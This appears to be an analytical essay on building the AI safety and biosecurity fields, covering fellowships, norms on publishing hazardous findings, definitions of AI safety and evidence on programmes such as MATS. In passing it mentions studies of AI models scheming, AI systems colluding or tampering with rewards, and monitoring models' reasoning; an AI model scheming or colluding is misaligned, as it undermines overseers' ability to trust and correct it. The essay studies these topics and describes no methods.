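Biosecurity fellowships mostly help people who already have these qualifications. The Emerging Leaders fellowship, for example, introduces them to one another. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reaches people earlier, with a competition in which small teams of students and young professionals write papers on a biosecurity problem. It has taken winners to meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva. Brown University's Game Changers fellowship began with only eight researchers. A small fellowship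 can still be important in biosecurity because it is meant to connect people or point them towards neglected problems, and the field does not depend on it for basic training.

The flow model probably has a different limit in biosecurity, which is the number of jobs. Universities produce many more microbiologists than the field employs, and professors supervise students as part of their ordinary work. Jobs depend heavily on government budgets, and when these fall, more fellowships may only add to the number of trained people who have to leave. Paying for a few lasting jobs might do more than paying for extra fellowships.

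AI has opened a quicker route into some kinds of biosecurity work. SPAR accepted biosecurity projects for the first time in spring 2026, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes the programme's first biosecurity track. BlueDot's biosecurity course focuses on biological threats that AI makes worse. At MATS, one group of fellows can work with Seth Donoughe, who directs AI research at SecureBio, and Luca Righetti of GovAI. Donoughe and Righetti suggest projects such as comparing the filters AI companies use to block dangerous biological requests, and measuring how much useful knowledge a model loses when its developers remove dangerous knowledge.

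None of this needs a high-containment laboratory, so a programmer can start within months. But Donoughe and Righetti want people who test models or design safeguards to know about biosecurity as well as programming, and a fellow who has never worked in a laboratory may not know which steps of an experiment are hard. A biologist who joins may need to learn programming first, through something like ARENA. The new route also leads to only one part of biosecurity. It can train someone to test how well an AI model answers questions about viruses, but detecting a new virus in a city's sewage still requires people who can take samples and sequence them.

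## Norms on good work, openness and who belongs

Norms are rules that people maintain by approving of those who follow them and disapproving of those who don't. In research, they cover what counts as good evidence, what to share and whom to treat as a colleague. A programmer who moves into biosecurity, for example, has to learn which results to keep quiet about, and may never find the rule written down. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recounts four ideals that the sociologist Robert Merton set out in 1942. Scientists should share their findings, judge a claim by its method and not by who makes it, put personal interest aside, and test one another's work sceptically. Researchers in both biosecurity and alignment have found reasons to withhold some findings, which makes their work harder for others to test.

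A small field's first norms can outlast the conditions that produced them. The first members supervise the next ones, comment on their work and decide whom to hire, so newcomers have good reason to copy their habits. In a field of 30 people, everyone soon hears when someone breaks a norm. Changing a habit alone can also put a researcher at a disadvantage. If everyone who could understand a result reads the same web forum, a researcher who publishes it elsewhere loses those readers. The people most likely to change the habits are those who dislike them, but they may leave or never join. Rapid growth can break this pattern, especially when many newcomers come from a field with strong habits of its own.

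### Asilomar and the bird flu papers

Biologists' best-known attempt to set a norm of caution began in July 1974, soon after they had learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and several colleagues publicly asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks better. The following February, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab, and a few experiments would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them in the following years as the work proved less dangerous than many had feared.

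The pause depended on scientists caring what their colleagues thought, because no law enforced it, and it seems to have held. But the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and most of the participants worked in one discipline and wanted to get back to their experiments. They were also deciding which experiments to do, while biologists later faced the harder question of what to do with a dangerous result that somebody had already obtained.

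That was the problem in 2011, when Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic. In December the US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to print the conclusions without the methods. The next month 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a pause in such experiments that was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year.

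Supporters of full publication argued that health officials could use the details to watch for similar changes in wild viruses, and that other scientists needed them to check the work. Opponents doubted that anyone was monitoring birds well enough to benefit, and pointed out that nobody can take back a published method. There was also no system for giving the details only to people who needed them. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

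The board had little chance of keeping the work secret by the time it was consulted. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and journal editors and reviewers had read the manuscripts. The scientists at Asilomar had an easier task because they met before most of the experiments took place.

### Information hazards

In 2011 Nick Bostrom named the general problem an "information hazard", meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. He distinguished several forms, including specific data, such as a genetic sequence, and the idea that something is possible. Attention can also be a hazard, when somebody points out which of many published facts is the dangerous one. Removing the methods from the H5N1 papers would have withheld the data but not the idea, and the dispute drew plenty of attention to the subject.

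Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, describes the same thing happening after scientists published a method for making a pox virus. Journalists explained the work's implications, which spread the hazard further than the paper alone would have. Esvelt thought part of the answer was to screen nearly all synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. His proposed system would use encryption to keep the screening confidential, so it could protect people without revealing much about the danger.

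*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that biological security is poorly suited to handling hazardous information because it was developed to control materials, which a laboratory can lock in a freezer. Information is now often the greater concern. The paper recommends that scientists try to anticipate hazards before starting an experiment, consider how much the result would help well-meaning and malicious people, and release it in the way that most disadvantages malicious people.

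Their cases include botulinum toxin H, which also shows a drawback of secrecy. In 2013 researchers in California reported a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence, because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. This was a reasonable precaution if they were right, but it slowed other scientists' efforts to check whether the toxin was as new or as dangerous as the California team had implied. Two years later, government researchers reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

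A norm of secrecy is fragile too, because one person can defeat it. Suppose ten groups independently discover the same dangerous fact, and each has a 5% chance of deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The fact becomes public 40% of the time, even though each group is very cautious. The groups could reduce this risk by consulting one another first and accepting the majority's view. Giving every group a veto would be too restrictive, since the most nervous of the ten could then suppress useful work.

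Secrecy is a particular problem for people trying to build a field. A student looking for a doctoral topic can't choose a problem that nobody will describe to her. Teachers of introductory courses have to leave out some of the cases that convinced them the subject was important. Experienced researchers can share those cases privately, but they will naturally start with people they know, which puts outsiders at a further disadvantage.

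Critics also struggle to judge claims when the evidence is secret. Filippa Lentzos doubted that terrorists could or would use very powerful biological weapons. If a funder's advisers reply that their best evidence is too dangerous to show her, she can't tell whether they are being responsible or are mistaken, and neither can politicians deciding on a budget. A field whose funding depends on such claims may stay wrong for a long time.

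Much of what biosecurity researchers know is not dangerous to share, however. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* distinguishes deliberate misuse from accidents and gives several examples of accidents. In 2015 the United States discovered that it had mistakenly sent out live rather than dead anthrax samples, in 575 shipments to eight countries over a decade. In 2003 and 2004, incidents at three laboratories infected six people with the SARS virus. An honest account of how such mistakes happened can help other laboratories avoid them and is of little use to an attacker. Researchers can therefore keep some methods secret and still be open about their failures, though laboratories may prefer to hide failures for reasons less defensible than security.

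### Why scientists warned openly about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists chose to explain the danger of mirror bacteria in public. Alongside their article in *Science*, they published a technical report of about 300 pages so that other experts could look for errors. They needed those experts because their argument depended on immunology, ecology and chemistry, and no single person knows all three well.

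Publishing the warning about mirror bacteria was easier to justify than publication in the H5N1 dispute. The scientists thought making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a great deal of money, so the warning gave an attacker little of immediate use. The people most likely to make one were legitimate researchers who might stop once they understood the risk.

Going public still carried a risk. The scientists told everyone that a mirror organism might be exceptionally dangerous, and they can't withdraw that idea if the technology becomes cheap. This approach is best suited to distant dangers that only a few skilled laboratories could bring about, and would be a poor way to handle a weapon that someone could make next year.

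### Publishing alignment research

Alignment researchers worry less about giving a terrorist instructions than about helping AI companies build powerful systems before anyone can control them. A better understanding of AI models can help make them safer, but it can also help companies make them more powerful. In 2022, for example, researchers designing a more efficient kind of language model tested their designs on small tasks taken from Anthropic's safety research on how models copy patterns.

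Reinforcement learning from human feedback has caused a longer argument. The method makes models follow instructions more reliably, which was an aim of alignment research and also made them much easier to sell. Critics think it brought money into AI and left less time to solve harder problems. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, replied in 2023 that it had sped up AI only modestly, because companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful. Neither side can observe what would have happened without the research.

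A small calculation shows what they would need to know. Suppose a result would save alignment researchers $s$ months of work if everyone could read it, and publishing it would bring dangerous systems $d$ months closer. If the authors keep it private, a fraction $f$ of the field benefits and nobody else does. Publishing is then better when

$$s - d > fs, \quad \text{or} \quad d < (1-f)s$$

If the result saves three months and a tenth of the field would see it privately, the authors should publish unless it brings dangerous systems at least 2.7 months closer. This favours openness for most papers, since few results speed up a large industry by that much. But the authors can only guess at $s$ and $d$, and their careers depend on publishing.

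In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly to avoid speeding up AI and partly so that its staff could think without worrying about whether to publish. Two years later its leaders said that the research they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Outsiders couldn't build on the work or learn much from its failure, and potential recruits had little way to judge whether MIRI was worth joining.

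In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan suggested a compromise for research into the inner workings of models. Researchers would publish most of their work widely, but would first show the findings most likely to speed up AI to a few trusted people. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that anyone who withholds material should list what is missing, explain why, say how others can get access, and name a condition for reconsidering. This would at least show critics where the gaps are. In biosecurity, though, even a list of what is missing may reveal sensitive information.

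AI companies complicate the norm because they have commercial reasons not to publish. According to Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their control over publications from about 2022, as they began to sell products. When a company says that a result is too dangerous to publish, outsiders can't easily tell whether it fears an accident, a competitor or bad publicity.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the culture of AI safety

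Sociologists call a community's habits of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as known its epistemic culture. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues used this idea to study what holds the AI safety community together. They traced the history of effective altruism, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) and AI safety. They then examined four areas in which members of the community meet, recruit and produce knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, these are online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

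A single newcomer may pass through all four. Suppose a student reads on a forum that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and finds forecasts that it will arrive within ten years. A career adviser suggests she work on alignment. She enters a competition that pays for solutions to a problem the field has already defined, then writes a paper for readers of the same forum. At each step she meets people who share the same starting assumptions. Someone who found the forecasts unconvincing would probably have dropped out at the second step.

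Ahmed and colleagues criticise how recruitment and research reinforce each other in this community. They think its moral convictions have become fused with its claims about the world, and that outsiders need to understand this before they can evaluate those claims. This matters to the public because members go on to work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so an official might hear the same opinion from all three and mistake it for independent agreement.

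The study shows how such a culture could mislead its members, but not how often that happens. By design, it doesn't look closely at other communities, such as researchers in AI ethics, so readers can't tell which habits are unique to AI safety. Frickel and Gross would expect any successful intellectual movement to recruit people and present its ideas persuasively, and the founders of bioethics did both.

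Defenders of the field can also point to people who came to share its worries by another route. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who made their reputations developing modern AI, signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The community also sometimes pays for disagreement. Also in 2023, Open Philanthropy held a competition for essays that might change its mind about AI risk. One top prize went to an argument that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, and another to a criticism of a well-known argument that AI systems will suddenly escape human control. Open Philanthropy chose the judges, so this wasn't an outside check, but a community that only wanted confirmation would be unlikely to have picked those winners.

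### Forums, preprints and outside checking

Much alignment research first appears on web forums such as LessWrong or on a preprint server, where authors post papers before peer review. A machine-learning conference takes at least three months to publish a paper, and Hobbhahn told Transformer that three months in this field was like three years elsewhere. Forum readers may respond in detail within a day. Authors can also post half-formed ideas, failed experiments and criticism of their friends there, which most journals wouldn't publish.

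In a 2023 post, David Krueger listed the reasons alignment researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual conferences. They said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy. Some said, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That last answer would worry most scientists, because the people a researcher doesn't want to talk to may be the ones who could find mistakes in the work.

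There are signs that this happens. Researchers in language processing have complained that newcomers who study the inner workings of models keep reinventing methods already in the literature. Some safety researchers are critical too. In a 2025 paper, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute compared studies of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with 1970s research on ape language, where scientists hoping to find language in apes read too much into a few striking cases. The Institute's researchers want better evidence because they take scheming seriously.

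To join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, a writer has to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. A norm about good work thus becomes a norm about who can join. The requirement keeps out a lot of poor writing, but it also means that the people who decide what counts as good work have already accepted the forum's standards.

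Much AI safety research does go through ordinary peer review. *Whose Safety?* (2026) identified 2,182 AI safety papers published from 2020 to 2025, and 97.1% of them appeared at machine-learning or language-processing venues. Nearly three-quarters of these papers were about understanding models' inner workings, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave. Very few dealt with catastrophic risks, the subject on which the field bases its appeal to the public. Much of the discussion of those risks may be on the forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, acknowledges that it leaves out preprints and forum posts.

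Peer review is no guarantee of a thorough check either. It is unpaid, and so many computer scientists now pass the job to a chatbot that a leading conference has condemned the practice. A stronger test is for an independent team to repeat the work or try to break it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* looked for this in ten alignment papers, and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. With a sample this small, the true share could still be as high as

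$$\frac{1.96^2}{10 + 1.96^2} \approx 28\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. Keivan Navaie, the author, coded the papers alone and treats the result as a pilot. The measure is also demanding, because other teams usually replicate a paper after it has come out. And without a matching sample of ordinary machine-learning papers, nobody can say whether alignment researchers are worse at this. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations seriously, which fits the forums' reputation for frankness. But authors can only admit to the weaknesses they have noticed.

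Navaie would require at least one hostile replication of every major safety claim. That would be expensive if each replication needed a leading company's computers or an unreleased model. Funders could start with the few results that other researchers or governments rely on most, and pay people from outside the community to test them. This would slow progress, which is a real drawback for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

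Biosecurity researchers have relied more on journals, since a biologist's career depends on publishing in them. Peer review checks whether an experiment worked, but a reviewer who can judge that well may know little about terrorism. Adding reviewers also exposes more people to a hazardous paper's contents.

### Who belongs to AI safety

The disagreement about catastrophic risk is also a disagreement about whose work counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include research on bias, privacy and misinformation. They reject two narrower definitions, one that limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems and another that treats it as a branch of safety engineering.

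They judge a definition by two tests. First, it should explain what the field's typical projects have in common. They argue that a definition based on catastrophe does this badly, because much central research consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model's training data may lead it to produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions. The engineering definition also does badly, because it leaves out philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power.

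The second test is whether the definition helps to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that a community should choose projects and expert advisers by how much harm they are likely to prevent, because any narrower rule will sometimes exclude a better project in favour of a worse one. They think work on catastrophic risks should get priority only if it is likely to prevent more harm than other work, which they doubt but accept is possible. They would like AI companies to merge their ethics and safety teams, and ethics and safety researchers to publish in the same places.

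Their second argument is weaker than the first, because it assumes that people can compare very different projects fairly. An audit of a hiring program is much easier to assess than a theory of deceptive AI. If funders tend to prefer what they can measure, a broad field may neglect speculative dangers even when those deserve more attention. A narrow field protects a neglected problem from that competition, which is one reason its founders wanted a field. That protection can last too long if the problem stops being neglected or turns out to be smaller than the founders thought.

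Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", something different groups can work on together without agreeing what it means. He compares a 2022 White House document, which put discrimination among the harms that safe systems should avoid, with a California bill that focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could be safe under one definition and unsafe under the other. The shared term lets both groups support the same institute or conference, but they have to argue over its meaning again when somebody must decide what to test.

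Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for problems common to AI ethics and AI safety instead of a common definition. They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, many of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups. They listed the risks and remedies each field studies. One of the two researchers then read every title and abstract and labelled each paper, first with its own field's categories and then with those of both fields. They treated a safety label on an ethics paper as a sign of overlap.

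| | Mostly in AI ethics | In both fields | Mostly in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | No way to contest a decision; unfair management by software; unequal environmental harm | Models that nobody can explain; unreliable tests; weak governance; malicious use | Malicious outside tampering with a system's rewards; AI systems that collude or improve themselves |
| Methods | Involving the people affected | Learning human preferences; explaining models' decisions | Monitoring models' written reasoning; tracing their internal circuits |

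Some of the overlap between AI ethics and AI safety is only in name. Researchers in both fields want to explain what a model does, but ethics researchers often want people to be able to hold someone responsible after a bad decision, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. The two fields' abstracts have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound similar. The two fields still seldom publish at the same venues. *Whose Safety?* found only 63 of its 2,182 safety papers at three ethics venues.

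The mapping can't show where one field ends and the other begins, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to sort the papers into two fields before comparing them. They also left out blog posts, where some of the sharpest disagreements take place, and the labels may be unreliable because one person assigned them. The mapping is more useful as a list of subjects on which the two groups might check each other's work.

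The definition and the mapping treat borderline projects differently. Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to refuse claims, and a team builds a tool that tells people why it refused theirs. If the team wants the agency to correct its mistakes, the project reduces harm, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count it as AI safety. If the team only wants people to understand and challenge decisions, the project may fall outside, because they treat that as a separate aim. Whether the same software counts could therefore depend on its makers' stated aim, which grant applicants can easily change. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's mapping, explaining models is a shared problem and the right to challenge a decision belongs mostly to ethics. A funder can't use the mapping to decide whether to call the project AI safety, but it is a reason to have one expert from each field review the project.

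Researchers also disagree about what counts as biosecurity. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* uses the word only for deliberate misuse and puts accidents under biosafety, while other researchers include accidents and even natural outbreaks. A programme to detect unfamiliar viruses in sewage could help with all three, so its staff can usually work without choosing a definition, though they may have to choose one when they apply to a funder that pays for work on only one of the three.

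Norms on openness conflict when a project belongs to both biosecurity and AI safety. Suppose a team tests whether an AI model can help with difficult work in virology. AI researchers would expect the team to publish the questions so that others could repeat the test, although developers might then train their models on the answers. Biosecurity researchers would want to withhold any question that taught the reader something dangerous. The team could publish its scoring method and overall results, and give the questions to several named groups with no stake in the outcome. Those groups could check the work, but a sceptical student without the right contacts would still have to trust their findings.

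## Do the programmes work?

Outsiders also have to trust much of what a training programme reports about its own results. MATS, for example, reports that 75% of its former fellows work in the field, but this figure doesn't show how much of that MATS caused or whether the fellows' research is any good. A funder who asks whether field-building works is asking four questions, and each needs different data.

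| Question | Data that could answer it | What those data leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the field grow? | Headcounts that follow the same rules each time | Why it grew |
| Did participants enter it? | Job records for everyone who took part | Whether they would have entered anyway |
| Did the programme cause that? | A comparison with similar people who did not take part | Whether they took jobs that others would have filled |
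| Did the work improve? | Judgements by experts who don't know who took part | Whether better research makes anyone safer |

Most published figures are about growth and placement, which are the easiest to measure.

### How fast AI safety has grown

Stephen McAleese counted the people working on AI safety in 2022 and again for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. In 2022 he estimated about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. By 2025 his estimates were about 600 and 500. Technical research had doubled in three years, a yearly growth rate of

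$$\left(\frac{600}{300}\right)^{1/3} - 1 \approx 26\%$$

But McAleese also fitted a curve to his yearly totals from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year. At that rate, 300 people would have become about 530.

The curve covers a longer period, but it is also flatter because McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 staff for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. A reader who knew the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high. His 2022 method assumed that an organisation began with one person and grew steadily. By that method, Anthropic, which has 40 people on his list, would have had about 11 in 2022, whereas the newer method gives it all 40.

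As a result, the yearly totals can rise only when somebody founds an organisation. McAleese's table lists 386 technical FTEs at organisations that existed by the end of 2022 and 243 at newer ones. Three of the older organisations, with 25 FTEs between them, have closed, which leaves a total of 604. Growth from 386 to 604 is only about 16% a year. That is probably too low, because some of the older teams must have grown after 2022. The 26% is probably too high, because some of the organisations McAleese added to his second list were already at work in 2022. Around 20% a year is a reasonable guess.

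One reader estimated that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If that is right, safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of AI researchers even as their number rises.

The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is less believable. It would mean growth of 71% a year, while McAleese's own fitted estimate is about 30%. About 60% of the non-technical staff in his 2025 table (294 of 489 FTEs) work at organisations that already existed in 2022. The total also depends heavily on how staff are counted. In the discussion of McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, five seemed a good conservative estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, because many of its 21 research fellows worked elsewhere. The 2025 table lists 25 for the centre. It also includes the AI Now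 Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mostly study harms from AI that is already in use, so the total depends on how broadly AI safety is defined.

Google Scholar profiles also suggest that governance research has grown. McAleese found 45 researchers who used the label "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. But researchers choose their own labels, and some of the 300 may have done the same work before the label became popular.

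The total for 2025 may well be too low. McAleese had to guess team sizes, and a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* named several organisations McAleese had never heard of. Another reader noticed that each new count also raised the figures for past years, and suggested that McAleese might be missing a third to a half of the field. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese said he suspected that the number of university researchers had grown faster than the number at new organisations.

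No comparable count of the whole field seems to have appeared in 2026, but there is one for AI companies. After four of them declined to tell a Bloomberg columnist how many people worked on safety, she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that the firm found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their staff. Anthropic had 119, three times McAleese's figure.

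Glass.ai used a broader definition that included fellows on temporary contracts and people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. McAleese counted 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and did not list xAI. Replacing his 85 with the 373 would raise his technical total by nearly half. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said that even the higher estimate was too low, but again gave no numbers.

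Job advertisements suggest even faster growth. According to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, said that vacancies related to AI safety had risen by 91% in 12 months. But the article's examples include child-safety analysts and policy strategists, whose work few alignment researchers would consider part of their field. The figure also counts vacancies, which may not all have been filled.

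None of this shows that field-builders caused the growth. The largest technical organisation founded after 2022 is the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government created while AI was constantly in the news. Training programmes may have supplied some of its staff, but the headcount doesn't show how many, or whom the institute would have hired without the programmes.

### Where MATS fellows went

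In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment.

Nobody knows what the other 54% were doing, but it is possible to work out the extremes. If none of them worked on alignment, the share among all former fellows would be

$$0.46 \times 0.78 \approx 36\%$$

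If all of them did, it would be $0.36 + 0.54 = 90\%$. The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme. People who have left a field are probably less inclined to answer a survey from a programme that trained them for it, so the true share may well be below 78%.

The 78% also combines the 49% of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment with the 29% who were doing research independently. Some independent researchers have a grant and a clear plan, and others are looking for work. One wrote that they had applied for AI safety jobs for years, found short grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they would add anything. If only jobs and internships count, the share of all former fellows working in alignment could be anywhere from 23% to 77%.

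One of the 72 said they worked on making AI more capable. MATS later corrected its count because two more such people had responded after it stopped collecting data. Including them would raise the share from 1.4% to about 4%. That is still small, but people whose work reflects badly on a programme may also be the slowest to reply, so the survey may undercount them.

MATS said in 2024 that it was separately looking up where each former fellow worked, since the information is usually public. This is better than a survey because it doesn't depend on people replying. In 2025 MATS advertised that 80% of those who had finished before 2025 worked on AI safety or security. If that figure came from a nearly complete search, it would largely settle how many MATS fellows go on to work in the field, but MATS did not explain its method in the advertisement.

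A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies. MATS (2026) analysed 106 of them and warned that successful, engaged people were more likely to answer. Its discussion says that 50% to 80% or more work at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort, but the table beside it gives at least 83% for every cohort and 101 of the 106 people overall. The table also lists 86 of the 106 as working at leading AI companies. At least 81 people would therefore have to be in both groups, although MATS describes the measure as a person's current type of employer. The coding is probably wrong, and it would be unwise to quote either column.

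The discussion also doesn't match the table on how MATS helped. According to the discussion, professional connections and a stronger CV "dominate the list", and skills were mentioned less often. In the table, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 connections and 21 a reference from a mentor, so skills narrowly came first. MATS's interpretation makes more sense if the CV, connections and references are grouped as ways of impressing an employer, because together they were mentioned 75 times.

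A fellowship that teaches skills can increase the number of people able to do good research, whereas one that mainly makes its fellows easier to hire may only change which capable people get the jobs.

### Asking people what influenced them

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports the 2023 results. The team asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

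| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot's online alignment course | 5 | 2% |

The results mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new, so its low ranking is weak evidence of its value today. They do suggest that student groups mattered a great deal for this generation. These groups, run by unpaid students, ranked above every fellowship, which few people would have predicted from the groups' budgets.

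The survey doesn't show that university groups are good at turning students into researchers, because it only covered people who had entered the field or were close to it. To learn how many participants enter the field, someone would have to track participants from the start. If 800 students had attended the groups that those 82 people named, the survey would include about 10% of them. If 8,000 had attended, it would include about 1%, but its results would look the same.

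A comparison group would help. If 25% of people in the field had belonged to a university group, but only 5% of equally able classmates who went into other work had, membership would be associated with a much higher chance of entering the field. If 20% of the classmates had belonged, the association would be weak. Medical researchers often use this design to look for causes of rare diseases, because they can start with the few people who are ill. But students who already care about AI are more likely to join an AI group, and a researcher would have to account for that prior interest.

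The survey team also noted that it had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building. Because a funder was asking the questions, people may have thought of the programmes it funded. The team tries to correct for this when it uses the results.

The effect of a programme also differs from the effect of a grant to it. 80,000 Hours may have changed somebody's career, but if other donors would have paid for its work, the 60% figure overstates what Coefficient Giving's money added. The money would have added most at organisations that could not have raised it elsewhere.

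Even people who credit a programme often mean that it saved them time. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says that a career grant and the GovAI fellowship gave him a quick start, but that he "probably would've eventually found [his] way into AI governance work regardless". His colleague Catherine Brewer thinks meeting people in Oxford who already cared about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner.

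A fellowship adds far more years of work to a field by bringing in people who would never have entered than by speeding up the entry of people who would have entered anyway. Suppose ten people enter a field after a fellowship and each works there for 20 years, for a total of 200 years. If two would never have entered without it and the other eight would have entered six months later, the fellowship has added $2 \times 20 + 8 \times 0.5 = 44$ years. Some people in AI safety would value the six months more highly, because they expect the next few years to be decisive.

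MATS asked a better question at the start of its winter 2023–24 programme: what would its 63 scholars most likely have been doing that winter if MATS had not existed? Asking at the start kept hindsight from affecting their answers. Twenty-four per cent said they would have done alignment research alone, and 13% said they would have done it with a mentor. Another 21% would have worked on something else at a technology company, and 13% would have taken classes.

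So up to 37% of the scholars would have been working on alignment anyway, and MATS gave most of that group a mentor they would otherwise have lacked. But the answers cover only one winter of their careers. Without MATS, someone who would have spent that winter at a software company might have entered AI safety the next year, and someone who would have worked on alignment alone might have given up by the spring.

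### What it costs to add a researcher

Cost estimates are no better than the estimates of cause that go into them. If a programme costs $c$ per participant, a share $p$ of participants enter the field, and a share $a$ of those would not have entered otherwise, then

$$\text{cost per added researcher} = \frac{c}{p \times a}$$

A MATS fellow in summer 2026 received at least $27,000 in stipend and computing. If 75% of fellows enter the field and half of those do so because of MATS, each added researcher costs $72,000. If MATS is the reason for only a tenth of those who enter, the cost is $360,000. The alumni surveys don't rule out either figure. Both figures leave out housing, staff and the time of experienced researchers, which may be the largest cost. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that taking one more scholar would have slowed their own projects.

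AI Safety Camp costs about $2,000 per participant, so it would match the lower MATS figure if only 3% of its participants entered the field because of it. This comparison favours cheap programmes, but it counts every added researcher equally, and a former MATS fellow may well start at a higher level.

Longterm Wiki's *Field Building Analysis* puts the cost of a career change at $5,000 to $40,000 and the share of trainees who change career at 37%. The wiki is machine-written, so these numbers need to be checked against the evaluations behind them before anyone relies on them. If half of those who changed career would have done so anyway, even correct figures would imply a cost of $10,000 to $80,000 for each person added to the field.

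The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tried to account for research quality in its 2023 models of its own programmes. It counted years of research and weighted them by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance. This is a sensible way to compare a student course with a workshop for professors, but someone has to choose the weights. Someone who thinks a brilliant researcher is worth 20 ordinary ones will rank the programmes differently from someone who thinks the ratio is three.

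### Comparing people who got in with people who didn't

The best evidence of whether these programmes work would come from comparing participants with people who wanted to take part and were good enough, but didn't get a place. Pierre Azoulay, Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness made a similar comparison in medicine. They followed 3,075 young American doctors who applied for research training at the National Institutes of Health between 1965 and 1975. Doctors competed for these places during the Vietnam War partly because the training counted as an alternative to military service. Participants were about twice as likely to take a research-focused job after their training as applicants who passed a first screening but were not chosen.

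The selectors may have noticed promise that the records don't show, so some of that difference could be a selection effect. The doctors also differed from MATS applicants, most of whom have already decided that AI safety matters. Many of the doctors mainly wanted to avoid the war and may have had no firm plan to do research, so the programme had plenty of room to change their minds. Still, the result makes it plausible that a fairly short period with leading researchers can change a career.

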